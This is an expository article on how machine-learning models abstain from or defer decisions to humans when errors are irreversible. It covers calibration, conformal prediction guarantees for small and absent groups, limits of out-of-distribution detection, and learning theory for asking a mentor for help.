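# Deferral and abstention for people outside a model's training population in irreversible decisions

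## How a model declines to decide, and what makes an error irreversible

Machine-learning models that read scans, sort patients or steer vehicles, in their simplest form, return an answer for every case. Where an error could kill someone or cause other irreversible harm, designers often let the model decide only when its confidence is high and send the remaining cases to a person. This protects someone only if the model's confidence drops on their case, and that confidence depends on training data in which some kinds of people are rare or absent. More data does not always help. In *We Count*, Jutta Treviranus describes vehicle models that, in a 2015 test, chose to run over a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. After training on many more wheelchair users, the models made the same choice "with greater confidence".

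### Abstaining, deferring and counting the answers

In selective prediction, also called abstention, a model answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. In deferral, the cases it doesn't answer go to a named human or to a fallback procedure, such as an emergency stop. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) makes the same distinction. An engineer can evaluate abstention by studying the model alone, but evaluating deferral also requires knowing how well the person who receives the cases performs on them.

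A neural network classifier's confidence score usually comes from the same calculation that picks its answer. The last layer produces one raw score per possible answer, and a function called softmax turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The model returns the answer with the largest number and uses that number as its confidence. The numbers add up to 1 however strange the input is, and they cover only the answers the designers provided.

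*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines two quantities that describe what a threshold does. The answer rate is the share of cases the model decides itself, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Suppose a model is given 1,000 patients' cases, decides 700 of them and gets 665 right. Its answer rate is 70% and its selective accuracy is 95%. Now suppose that 40 of the 700 cases come from a small group and the model gets 28 of them right. Its selective accuracy for that group is 70%, which can't be seen from the overall figure.

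Papers on selective prediction call the answer rate "coverage", but the word has a different meaning in conformal prediction. Conformal prediction is a method that outputs a set of possible answers, such as "pneumonia or heart failure", and makes the set large enough to contain the true answer at a chosen average rate. Set coverage is how often the set contains the true answer. A hospital might run a conformal method with 90% set coverage and let the model act alone only when the set contains a single diagnosis. If that happens for four patients in ten, the answer rate is 40%.

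*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that raising a threshold usually makes a model more accurate on the cases it answers but also makes it reject more cases, so someone has to balance the error rate against the rejection rate. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this trade-off in breast screening. Its scheme puts two cutoffs on a model's risk score. The software automatically escalates cases above the upper cutoff and sets aside cases below the lower one, while those in the "gray zone" between them go to mandatory human review. The scheme was applied to two mammography products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. At the strictest setting, which allows no missed cancers among the cases set aside, one product set aside 29.0% of patients and the other 16.7%. The product that set aside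 fewer was better on the standard measure of how well scores rank sick patients above healthy ones (0.928 against 0.882). A model can therefore be good at telling patients apart and still be poor at identifying which cases it can safely decide alone. The method also chose its cutoffs using the same dataset in which it missed no cancers, so that result is not guaranteed for patients unlike those in the dataset.

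### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, either overall or within a group. A model that gives 0.9 confidence to a hundred cases and gets ninety right is calibrated at that level. Recent language models have often been very poorly calibrated. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured the raw answer probabilities of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, on medical exam questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) asked five models to forecast events traded on a prediction market.

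| Model and task | Stated confidence | Actually right | Answers at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical questions in English | above 99% | 65.6% | 68.9% of questions |
| Qwen, medical questions in Arabic | above 99% | 52.0% | 54.6% of questions |
| Claude Opus 4.5, forecasts of events | 90% or more | 70% | 20 forecasts |

The Claude figure is based on so few forecasts that one more correct answer would have changed it by five points. The Qwen figures are more reliable, but the English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so the difference in exams, as well as language, may contribute to the gap between the two rows.

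A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. A human tester answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly but came within 0.002 of Claude's Brier score. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, larger models were generally more accurate, but their calibration did not improve correspondingly, and no prompt wording reliably fixed it.

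Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a model's average confidence. It divides the model's raw scores by one fixed number before softmax turns them into probabilities, which makes extreme confidence more moderate. On the medical questions, this removed most of the calibration error but did not make the scores useful. For Jais, a model built for Arabic, 98% of the Arabic test questions ended up in two narrow bands of confidence near 0.27 to 0.35, about the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that has 30% confidence in nearly every answer and is right 30% of the time is well calibrated, but no threshold can separate its good answers from its bad ones. A single number fitted to everyone also generally cannot correct the confidence scores for two groups if those scores are wrong by different amounts.

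### Ways of being outside the training population

A model can go wrong because a case is hard or because it is new. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call abstaining on hard cases ambiguity rejection and abstaining on new ones novelty rejection. A case is hard when the recorded features do not determine the answer, so that two patients with identical measurements can have different diseases, or when the model's form is too simple for the real pattern. Extra data does not solve either problem. A case is new when it is too dissimilar to anything in the training set.

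Such an input is more commonly called out-of-distribution, or OOD. An OOD detector scores how much an input differs from the training data, and often filters inputs before they reach the model. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a filter that shares nothing with the model cannot learn from the model's mistakes. A confidence threshold, by contrast, uses the model's own output, so it is only as good as the confidence score.

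A person can be new to a model in three ways. Members of an under-represented group appear in the training data, but too rarely for the model to learn them well. Members of an absent group do not appear in it at all. Other people have familiar features in an unusual combination. Whether a person fits any of these descriptions depends on the dataset. The same patient may be ordinary for a model trained in one hospital and belong to a group absent from another hospital's data.

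Under-representation is partly a problem of sample size, and more examples from the same group help. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. They trained tens of thousands of models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant and ran them on the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in which patients they were trained on, the estimates for one patient typically spread over a range of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 400 training patients, and 0.04 with 10,000.

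A larger training set did far less to reduce the other differences. When the researchers also varied the type of model, the way of measuring the tumor and the hospital that supplied the training patients (Leuven, Rome or Malmö), the range of a patient's estimates across models averaged 0.39 even with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient it was 0.99. On average, 11% of models placed a patient on the opposite side of the usual threshold for surgery from the majority, compared with 12% with 400 training patients. These figures combine the effects of modeling choices and differences between hospitals, so they do not isolate the effect of coming from outside the training population. They do show that a larger dataset is no substitute for a different one, and a group absent from the training data needs a different one. Anyone who looks at only one trained model sees a single estimate per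 patient and none of this variation.

An OOD detector can flag people from a group absent from the training data only if the system's inputs distinguish them from other people. Some conditions, for example, change what a normal blood test result is for the people who have them. If such a person's result falls in the usual range and nothing else in the input reflects the condition, the input matches other people's, and no score computed from it can set that person apart.

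An OOD detector may also miss unusual combinations of familiar features. Jones and colleagues give the example of detecting pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so tubes and fluid tend to appear together in the training images, and a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, because it counts the missing tube as evidence of health. An OOD detector may not flag their X-rays, because the training images include plenty of lungs with fluid and plenty of chests without tubes. These patients are also the ones who most need the diagnosis, because they may not have been treated yet.

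### Irreversible errors

In this section, a decision is irreversible if no later correction can repair the harm it causes when it is wrong. The term needs a definition because, as Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way, even the loss of an afternoon spent on tennis. Sunstein identifies two more useful meanings. One is the loss of an option, which makes waiting valuable when better information may come. The other is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, which no amount of another good can properly replace. Sunstein had extinct species and a changed climate in mind, but a death also fits both meanings.

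Article 7 of the EU AI Act, due to come into force from December 2027, lists what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk category. One criterion is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights cannot count as easily reversible under this criterion, even though many injuries heal. This presumption still makes sense, because the person who sets a threshold seldom knows in advance which errors will be reversible.

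An irreversible error can't be remedied by an appeal, a second opinion or a refund, which make an occasional wrong answer tolerable elsewhere. Irreversibility also makes it more harmful to learn from errors. If a group makes up one in a thousand of a system's cases and the system is wrong on a fifth of them, the operator has to process about half a million cases to collect a hundred examples of the error, and by then a hundred people have suffered irreparable harm.

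### When a model should pass a case on

The standard rule for abstention goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best achievable tradeoff between errors and rejections. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a fixed loss *c*, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of a rejection loss of 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Above the threshold, a higher chance makes no difference, so the model answers at 0.88 just as it does at 0.96.

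Deferring a case to a human adds two sources of loss, because the human can also be wrong and because passing the case on takes time and labor. A wrong decision has a loss of 1, whoever makes it. Let *p* be the model's true chance of being right about a case, *h* the human's error rate and *d* the loss from delay, measured in the same units.

- If the model decides, the expected cost is 1 − *p*.
- If the model defers, the expected cost is *h* + *d*.

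Deciding does less expected harm than deferring when 1 − *p* < *h* + *d*, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − *h* − *d*. If the human errs in 5% of cases (*h* = 0.05) and a delay does a hundredth as much harm as an error (*d* = 0.01), the threshold for *p* is 0.94.

Under the same formula, making errors more irreversible raises the threshold, but only up to a limit. If errors become ten times as grave and the nuisance of delay stays the same, *d*, which measures delay relative to the gravity of an error, falls to 0.001 and the threshold rises from 0.94 to 0.949. However grave the error becomes, the threshold never passes 0.95, which is 1 − *h*, because the human's mistakes are as irreversible as the model's. Higher stakes therefore justify more deferral only where the human is more likely than the model to be right.

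All of this assumes that *p* is the model's true chance of being right, but a deployed system has only the model's stated confidence. Suppose that confidence is 0.97 for 1,000 people, but the model is right about only 80% of them. Because 0.97 is above the 0.94 threshold, the model decides all 1,000 cases and makes 200 errors, rather than the 30 its stated confidence implies. If it had deferred them all, the human would have made 50 errors and the delay would have added harm equivalent to 10 more, for a total of 60. The misplaced confidence therefore adds harm equivalent to 140 errors.

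The model can still pass a calibration check across the whole population. Suppose those 1,000 people are among 20,000 for whom the model's confidence is 0.97. If it makes 200 errors on the 1,000 and 400 on the other 19,000, its overall error rate is 600 in 20,000, or 3%, which is the rate that a confidence of 0.97 implies.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports the general result behind the example, that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. An operator could also set a separate threshold for each group of people, and in the example a threshold of 0.98 for the 1,000 would send all of them to the human. But the operator would have to know who belongs to the group when deciding, and would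 need enough past cases from the group to discover the problem, while an absent group has none.

### When deferral stops helping

The worked example assumed that the model could defer to a competent human and that the delay would do little harm. If either assumption is false, the comparison for the same 1,000 people changes quickly.

| Human error rate on this group | Cost of delay per person | Errors if the model decides | Cost of deferring, in errors |
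|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 200 | 60 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 200 | 210 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 200 | 250 |

If the human is as inaccurate on the group as the model is, deferral adds delay without reducing errors. With *d* at 0.01, deferral is worthwhile only if the human's error rate is below 19%. The *h* in the formula is therefore the error rate on the people who actually reach the human, and a clinic's average error rate is a poor estimate of it when the clinic also rarely sees such people.

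In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study chains of models in which a small model passes cases to a larger one, but the same mathematics applies when the second decider is a human. The best possible rule defers when the second decider's chance of being right exceeds the first one's by more than a set penalty for deferring. A plain threshold on the first model's confidence matches that rule if the second decider is equally reliable on every case. It can fail if the second decider is a specialist, good on some cases and weak on others, because many of the low-confidence cases passed on are then ones the specialist handles even worse. If a model has the same 80% chance of being right about two patients, a threshold defers both or neither, even if the doctor on duty would be right 95% of the time about one and 70% about the other.

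Human reliability varied in the mammography data. Kim and colleagues report that radiologists were over 98% accurate on the cases the software was most confident were cancer and struggled, as the software did, with those in the gray zone. They were least accurate on the cases it was most confident were healthy, where they raised many false alarms. The comparison favors the software because, at the strictest setting, the two confident zones contain by construction only cases it got right. Still, the deferred cases are those in the gray zone, and a second reader who also finds those images difficult is a weaker safeguard than their average accuracy suggests.

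Deferral can still help, because a human often has information the model lacks, a possibility Mozannar and Sontag include in their account of deferral. A doctor can examine the patient, ask about a condition the record has no field for, or call a colleague who has seen it before. An ambiguous image may be hard for both the model and the doctor, but if the only problem is that the training data lacked patients like this one, a doctor who can talk to her may have no difficulty. Deferral can help most in such cases, provided the model's confidence falls far enough to trigger it.

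Delay depends partly on how much labor a policy requires, and strict policies require a great deal. When Kim and colleagues imposed a rule that no cancer could be missed, the best policy for one of the products was to set no case aside and leave all but the most certain positives to radiologists. A longer queue raises *d* for everybody in it, and also raises *h* if reviewers hurry.

The other part is the harm done by waiting. With a human error rate of 5%, deferral in the example breaks even when *d* reaches 0.15, meaning that waiting harms 15 in every 100 people as much as a wrong decision would. That is far-fetched for a routine scan but plausible for a patient who is bleeding or a vehicle a second away from a pedestrian. In those cases graver errors no longer shrink *d*, because the delay kills in the same way as the mistake. No human can take over the vehicle in that second, so the system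 uses whatever fallback its designers chose in advance. Braking hard or treating at once is itself a decision, with its own error rate for people the model does not recognize.

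## What statistical guarantees can promise to small and absent groups

A confidence threshold relies on the model's stated confidence being accurate. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds for any model, however poor, as long as new cases come from the same population as the calibration data. But the guarantee is an average over that population, so it has limited value for a small group within it, and it does not cover people missing from the data.

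### How split conformal prediction works

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with a simple version called split conformal prediction, which has four steps.

1. Divide the labeled data in two and train the model on one part only. The other part is the calibration set.
2. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the model's prediction fits the true answer. For a diagnosis, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the patient's actual disease.
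3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick a cutoff. With *n* calibration cases and an allowed error rate *a*, the cutoff is the score in position (1 − *a*)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, output every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 calibration patients and an allowed error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every disease to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. For example, if the model gives pneumonia 0.70, heart failure 0.20 and a blood clot 0.10, the set is "pneumonia or heart failure".

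The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces high scores, which raise the cutoff and make the sets larger.

The guarantee applies to patients as a whole, not separately to those whose set contains a single diagnosis, the ones a deferral system lets the model decide alone. Suppose these are 40 of every 100 patients and set coverage is 90%. The method may then miss the true diagnosis for 10 of the 100, and all 10 could be among the 40, in which case the model would be wrong about a quarter of the patients it decided alone.

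### What the average can hide

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with the ranges right 95% of the time. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet that rate, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else. If 4% of the patients are under 25, being right 99% of the time for the others is enough, and a clinic that checked only its overall record would not detect the problem.

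This can happen because everyone shares one cutoff. If the model fits a group badly, the group's scores are high, but a small group barely moves the cutoff. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the calibration set and all its scores are higher than everyone else's. The 90% cutoff then rises only from the 90th to about the 91st percentile of the majority's scores, and the prediction sets still miss the true answer for everyone in the group. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found such shortfalls among high-risk subgroups in Alzheimer's research data.

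Each patient would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly her own features. No useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data, a result that Barber and colleagues credit to the statisticians Vladimir Vovk, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. In rough outline, the proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares an ordinary population with a second one that is identical except that one person in a billion has a chosen patient profile and always has a chosen outcome. These can be any profile and any outcome, even an absurd one. A sample of a few thousand people from the second population will almost certainly include none of these rare people, so it will look the same as a sample from the first.

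In the second population, a method with a 90% guarantee for every profile must include the absurd outcome in that profile's set at least 90% of the time. Because the method cannot tell the two populations apart, it must do the same in the first. The argument works for any outcome, so every outcome must be in the set at least 90% of the time. If the outcome is a number, such as blood pressure, the range is infinitely wide at least 90% of the time, even in an ordinary population. The proof assumes that features vary continuously, so that no exact profile recurs. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a different proof of the same impossibility.

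### Protecting every group above a given size

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which covers every group that makes up at least a given share of the population rather than every individual. A crude method that always achieves this is to make the overall error rate low enough. If the sets miss the true answer for at most 0.1% of people overall, they cannot miss it for more than 10% of a group that is 1% of the population, because those misses alone would exceed 0.1% of everybody. In general, to keep the error rate at or below *a* in every group with a share of at least *s*, this method needs an overall error rate of at most *a* × *s*. Their example is 95% coverage for every group of at least 10%, which this method achieves with 99.5% coverage overall.

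Their main theorem, which applies to numerical outcomes and continuous features, is that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the data. This is because "every possible group" includes some very odd ones, such as the 1% of patients whose outcomes are the most surprising given their features. When no two patients have identical measurements, a long enough list of measurements can pick out exactly these patients, so they count as a group. The method must be right about 90% of them too, so its ranges have to be wide enough to cover very unusual outcomes.

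The table shows the overall set coverage that this crude method needs and how wide the ranges become if the model's errors follow a bell curve.

| Smallest group protected at 90% | Set coverage needed overall | Width compared with an ordinary 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people | 99% | 1.6 times |
| 1% of people | 99.9% | 2.0 times |
| 0.1% of people | 99.99% | 2.4 times |

The theorem allows a method to meet its target with a slightly shorter average range by occasionally returning an empty set at random. In the 1% case, the reduction is less than 1%.

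A range twice as wide may be acceptable for blood pressure. When a model chooses among diagnoses, the stricter level requires each set to include every disease the model has not almost ruled out. Fewer sets then contain a single answer, so more patients go to the human, most of them from groups the model already handled well. The stricter level guarantees nothing to an absent group unless the sets contain every possible answer. The group's share of the calibration population is zero, so all its members could be misdiagnosed without counting toward the allowed errors.

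### Groups named in advance

Nobody would think to protect most of the groups the theorem covers. Its limit no longer applies if the designers list the groups that matter beforehand. The method sorts the calibration cases by group and computes a separate cutoff for each, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds within every listed group. Only the number of a group's members in the calibration set then matters, not the group's share of the population.

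When a group has too few calibration cases, the formula for the cutoff points to a score beyond the end of the list. The method then treats the cutoff as infinite and returns every possible answer. This is the safe way for a deferral system to fail, because the system sends a patient to a human when the set contains every answer. A group with no calibration cases is always deferred, provided the designers defined it as a group and the records show who belongs to it.

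Designers can lose this protection by trying to make the sets smaller. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes a method that pools classes of answers with similar scores and gives each pool a shared cutoff. Classes with too few cases to join a pool get a cutoff computed from all the calibration data. This makes the sets for these rare classes more informative, but the guarantee covers them only as part of an overall average, which can hide their errors.

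When groups are defined by the answer, such as a disease, rather than by kind of person, each disease gets its own cutoff. The guarantee is then that 90% of patients with a given disease will have it in their set of possible diagnoses. A disease with too few calibration cases goes into every patient's set. If the model may act only on sets with a single answer, one such disease prevents it from deciding any case alone, except when that disease is the only answer left. A disease missing from the designers' list can never enter a set, so coverage for patients who have it is zero.

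Separate cutoffs also require each person to belong to only one group, but a patient may be over 80, female and an immigrant. Barber and colleagues handle overlap by giving each person the most cautious cutoff among all their groups. According to *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023), this can be very hard to compute and can produce needlessly wide ranges. The paper introduces a method that covers each overlapping group at the target rate or above, and proves that the excess is at most the number of groups divided by roughly the number of calibration cases expected from that group. With a 90% target, 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, coverage for a group that makes up 10% of people is between 90% and 92%. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper limit is 110%, which rules nothing out, so the group's prediction sets may be too large to be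 useful. A randomized version of the method hits the target exactly.

### How many cases a small group needs

The third step of the procedure sets a minimum number of calibration cases, because the position (1 − *a*)(*n* + 1) must not exceed *n*. This requires *n* to be at least 1/*a* − 1, so a group needs 9 cases for an allowed error rate of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, the method has to return every possible answer.

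Reaching the minimum does not make the guarantee dependable, because it is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that when the calibration set is small, actual set coverage is often well below this average. With 9 cases and a target error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the highest of the 9 scores. True set coverage for the group is then below 80% if all 9 cases fall in the easiest 80% of the group, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 13%. With 999 cases and a target error rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about a 37% chance that the true error rate is above the target.

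An operator who wants to be confident about the actual system needs more cases. Suppose the operator requires 95% confidence that lethal errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a group's cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at 2,995 cases. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error.

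All of those roughly 3,000 cases must be free of errors. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error.

The cases must also be ones the model decides itself. If it defers 60% of the group's cases, the operator needs about 7,500 members of the group to get 3,000 decided cases. If one patient in a thousand belongs to the group, that requires records from about 7.5 million patients. The operator can collect the cases without endangering anyone by running the model on past cases or in the background while humans make the decisions. But someone must establish the true answer for each case, and the model and the population must stay the same in the meantime.

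Calibrating several named groups together does not remove the need for data from each one. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a limit on how far the coverage of a group's prediction sets can fall below the target once a system is calibrated. The limit grows with one over the square root of the group's share, so a group a hundredth the size of another can have ten times the shortfall. Duchi also proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

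Dividing people into smaller groups makes each group more uniform but leaves fewer cases for setting its cutoff. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) shows that the measured coverage of prediction sets in a subgroup is sure to be near its target only if the subgroup's calibration set and the separate sample used to test it are both large.

### Reweighting for a different population

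A hospital may serve a different mix of patients from the one in the calibration data. If the mix is the only difference, reweighting the calibration scores can restore the average guarantee. Each score's weight is that kind of patient's share of the new population divided by their share of the calibration data. For example, if patients over 80 make up 5% of the calibration data and 50% of the new hospital's patients, each of their scores gets a weight of 10 and each younger patient's score gets a weight of about 0.5, which shifts the cutoff.

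The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book requires that every kind of patient in the new population had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. An absent group violates this condition. Calculating the weight for its members would mean dividing by zero, and the calibration data contain no scores from the group to multiply by that weight.

For a group that is nearly absent, the method can still fail safely. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 patients, only one of them from a group that makes up half of the new population. That patient's score has a weight of 500, and the other 999 scores have a combined weight of 500. A new patient from the group adds another 500, and because her score is unknown, the method treats it as infinitely bad. Her weight is a third of the total, more than the allowed error rate of 10%, so the method returns every possible answer and a human takes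 the case.

This works only if the operator knows the correct weights. An operator who does not know the group exists will give its members ordinary weights, so they will get an ordinary cutoff.

Reweighting also assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same chances of each outcome in both populations. An unrecorded condition can break that assumption, and no weight calculated from the records can correct for it. Gibbs and colleagues extend the guarantee to every population change in a family that the designers specify in advance. But these changes only reweight people who could already have appeared in the data, so none adds a new kind of person.

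### When a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar people

Designers who cannot name the absent groups might hope that an OOD detector will flag members of those groups. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a detector trained only on familiar inputs can learn to flag unfamiliar ones. The paper defines detection as learnable if, as the training data grow, the detector's error rate approaches the best that its type of model can achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are within a specified range of possibilities.

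"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detecting unfamiliar inputs is generally not learnable when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a blood test result falls in a certain range for 20% of the training population and 50% of an absent group. If the absent group makes up 1% of patients, flagging everyone in that range catches 0.5% of all patients and needlessly flags about 20%. If it makes up 90% of patients, the same rule catches 45% and needlessly flags 2%. The best rule depends on how common the absent group is, which the training data can't show because they are identical in both cases.

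Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even if no input could come from both populations. For detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that this separation makes detection learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removes the restriction on the type of detector and still finds that separation alone is not enough. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a detector that allows for all of them has to flag nearly everything.

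Garov and Chaudhuri also calculated that in this situation, if a fraction *q* of cases is unfamiliar, then for any detector there are separated populations on which its expected error rate is at least *q*(1 − *q*). When 10% of cases are unfamiliar, this minimum is 9%, only one percentage point below the error rate of a detector that never flags anyone.

Fang and colleagues define an unfamiliar input as one whose correct answer is missing from the model's list of possible answers, such as a patient with a new disease. Garov and Chaudhuri define it as one that comes from outside the training population. Their definition is closer to the problem of absent groups, because a patient from an absent group often has a disease that is on the list.

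Both papers also describe conditions under which detection is learnable. One is a known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri's detector accepts a new input only if it lies within that distance of a training example, and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with more data it flags fewer familiar ones. The familiar inputs it wrongly flags come mostly from people with few near neighbors in the data, including many from under-represented groups, and a deferral system leaves those decisions to a human. No one can calculate in advance how much data will be enough unless the familiar inputs also lie within a known, bounded range.

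The minimum distance has to come from outside the training data, because those data contain no unfamiliar people. Fang and colleagues consider such a gap realistic for images that differ clearly in both content and style. It is much less plausible for two patients who differ in one gene or one unrecorded diagnosis. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have such convenient properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere and that different settings need different detectors.

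### Assumptions that allow stronger guarantees

If outcomes change gradually with a patient's features, we can learn about one patient from others who resemble her. Barber and colleagues cite methods that, under this assumption, approach the right set coverage for each individual as data grows without limit. For a fixed amount of data, they instead offer a guarantee for large enough groups of similar patients, where a group is everyone within some distance of a given profile.

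That guarantee is useful only if the number of features is small compared with the number of calibration cases. When there are more than twice as many features as cases, protecting all groups of similar patients is provably as hard as protecting every possible group. A scan of 512 by 512 pixels has about 262,000 features if each pixel is a feature, so the limit would apply to any hospital with fewer than about 131,000 calibration scans. Summarizing each scan in a few dozen numbers avoids the limit, but then two patients who differ in a way the summary leaves out count as similar.

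Designers can also assume that the model fits an absent group about as well as it fits everyone else. One shared cutoff would then give the group's prediction sets roughly the right coverage. The assumption may well be true for some groups, but designers can test it only with cases from the group that have known answers. A system can gather such cases during use if it refers every unfamiliar case to a human helper for an answer.

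## Theory of asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

Referring every unfamiliar case to a human is practical only if the system needs to ask less often as it gets answers. In the 1970s, economists worked out when it is worth delaying a single decision to learn more. Computer scientists have since proved that under some conditions a learning system can ask less and less often without causing a disaster, and that under others it can't.

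### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when a decision is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain, the chance to learn more before deciding has a value of its own. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, while preserving it now keeps both options open, and people may learn more about its value in the meantime. An ordinary cost-benefit study compares clearing the forest with preserving it forever and leaves out the option of deciding later.

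The same reasoning applies to a risky treatment. Suppose that treating a patient now gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. A test would show for certain whether the treatment will help, but the test and the delay together subtract 2 from the value. If the doctor tests first and treats only if the treatment will help, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. The table shows how the best choice depends on the size of the loss.

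| Loss if the treatment is wrong | Treat now | Never treat | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 200 | −11 | 0 | 7 |

If the doctor can undo an error, the loss from it might be only 5. Treating now is then best, because the test costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.5. If the loss is 50, treating now is better than never treating, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit study, but waiting for the test is better still. In this example, waiting is best whenever the loss exceeds 20.

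Waiting is valuable only for what the test reveals. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. For a patient from outside a model's training population, the test may be the opinion of a doctor who has rarely seen anyone like her. Suppose this doctor approves every treatment that would help but catches only half of the harmful ones. With a loss of 200, waiting then yields −3, better than treating now but worse than never treating. The doctor must catch at least 65% of the harmful treatments for waiting to be worthwhile.

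Waiting can do harm too, and the chapter gives the example of warming that continues while governments postpone action.

### A model in which one mistake is final

Arrow and Fisher's argument concerns a single decision, but a medical system makes thousands and could reuse a doctor's answer about one patient for similar patients. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learning system, or agent, that reuses answers in this way. In each round, the agent receives an input, such as a patient's record, and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor what they would do.

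Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of the payoffs, so an agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of doing so.

In most learning theory, payoffs add up, so an agent can make up for early mistakes by doing well later. An algorithm counts as successful if its average loss per round falls toward zero. This standard is too weak when errors are irreparable, because an average loss of 1% over 10,000 rounds could mean 100 deaths. Plaut and colleagues consider the chance of completing the whole run without an irreparable error. They define regret as the mentor's chance of doing so minus the agent's, and look for algorithms whose regret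 falls toward zero as runs get longer. Regret can fall this way because the agent knows the length of the run in advance and can be more cautious in a longer one. The share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help should also fall toward zero.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs an assumption to apply an answer to a new case. The paper's assumption, "local generalization", is that if the agent uses the mentor's action for one input on another, the chance of catastrophe changes by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two inputs. If *L* is 0.5 and two patients are 0.02 apart, giving one the treatment the mentor chose for the other adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

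### Why the agent generally has to keep asking

The paper proves that even with local generalization, an algorithm whose rate of asking for help falls toward zero is, in some situations, almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long run, although the mentor never would.

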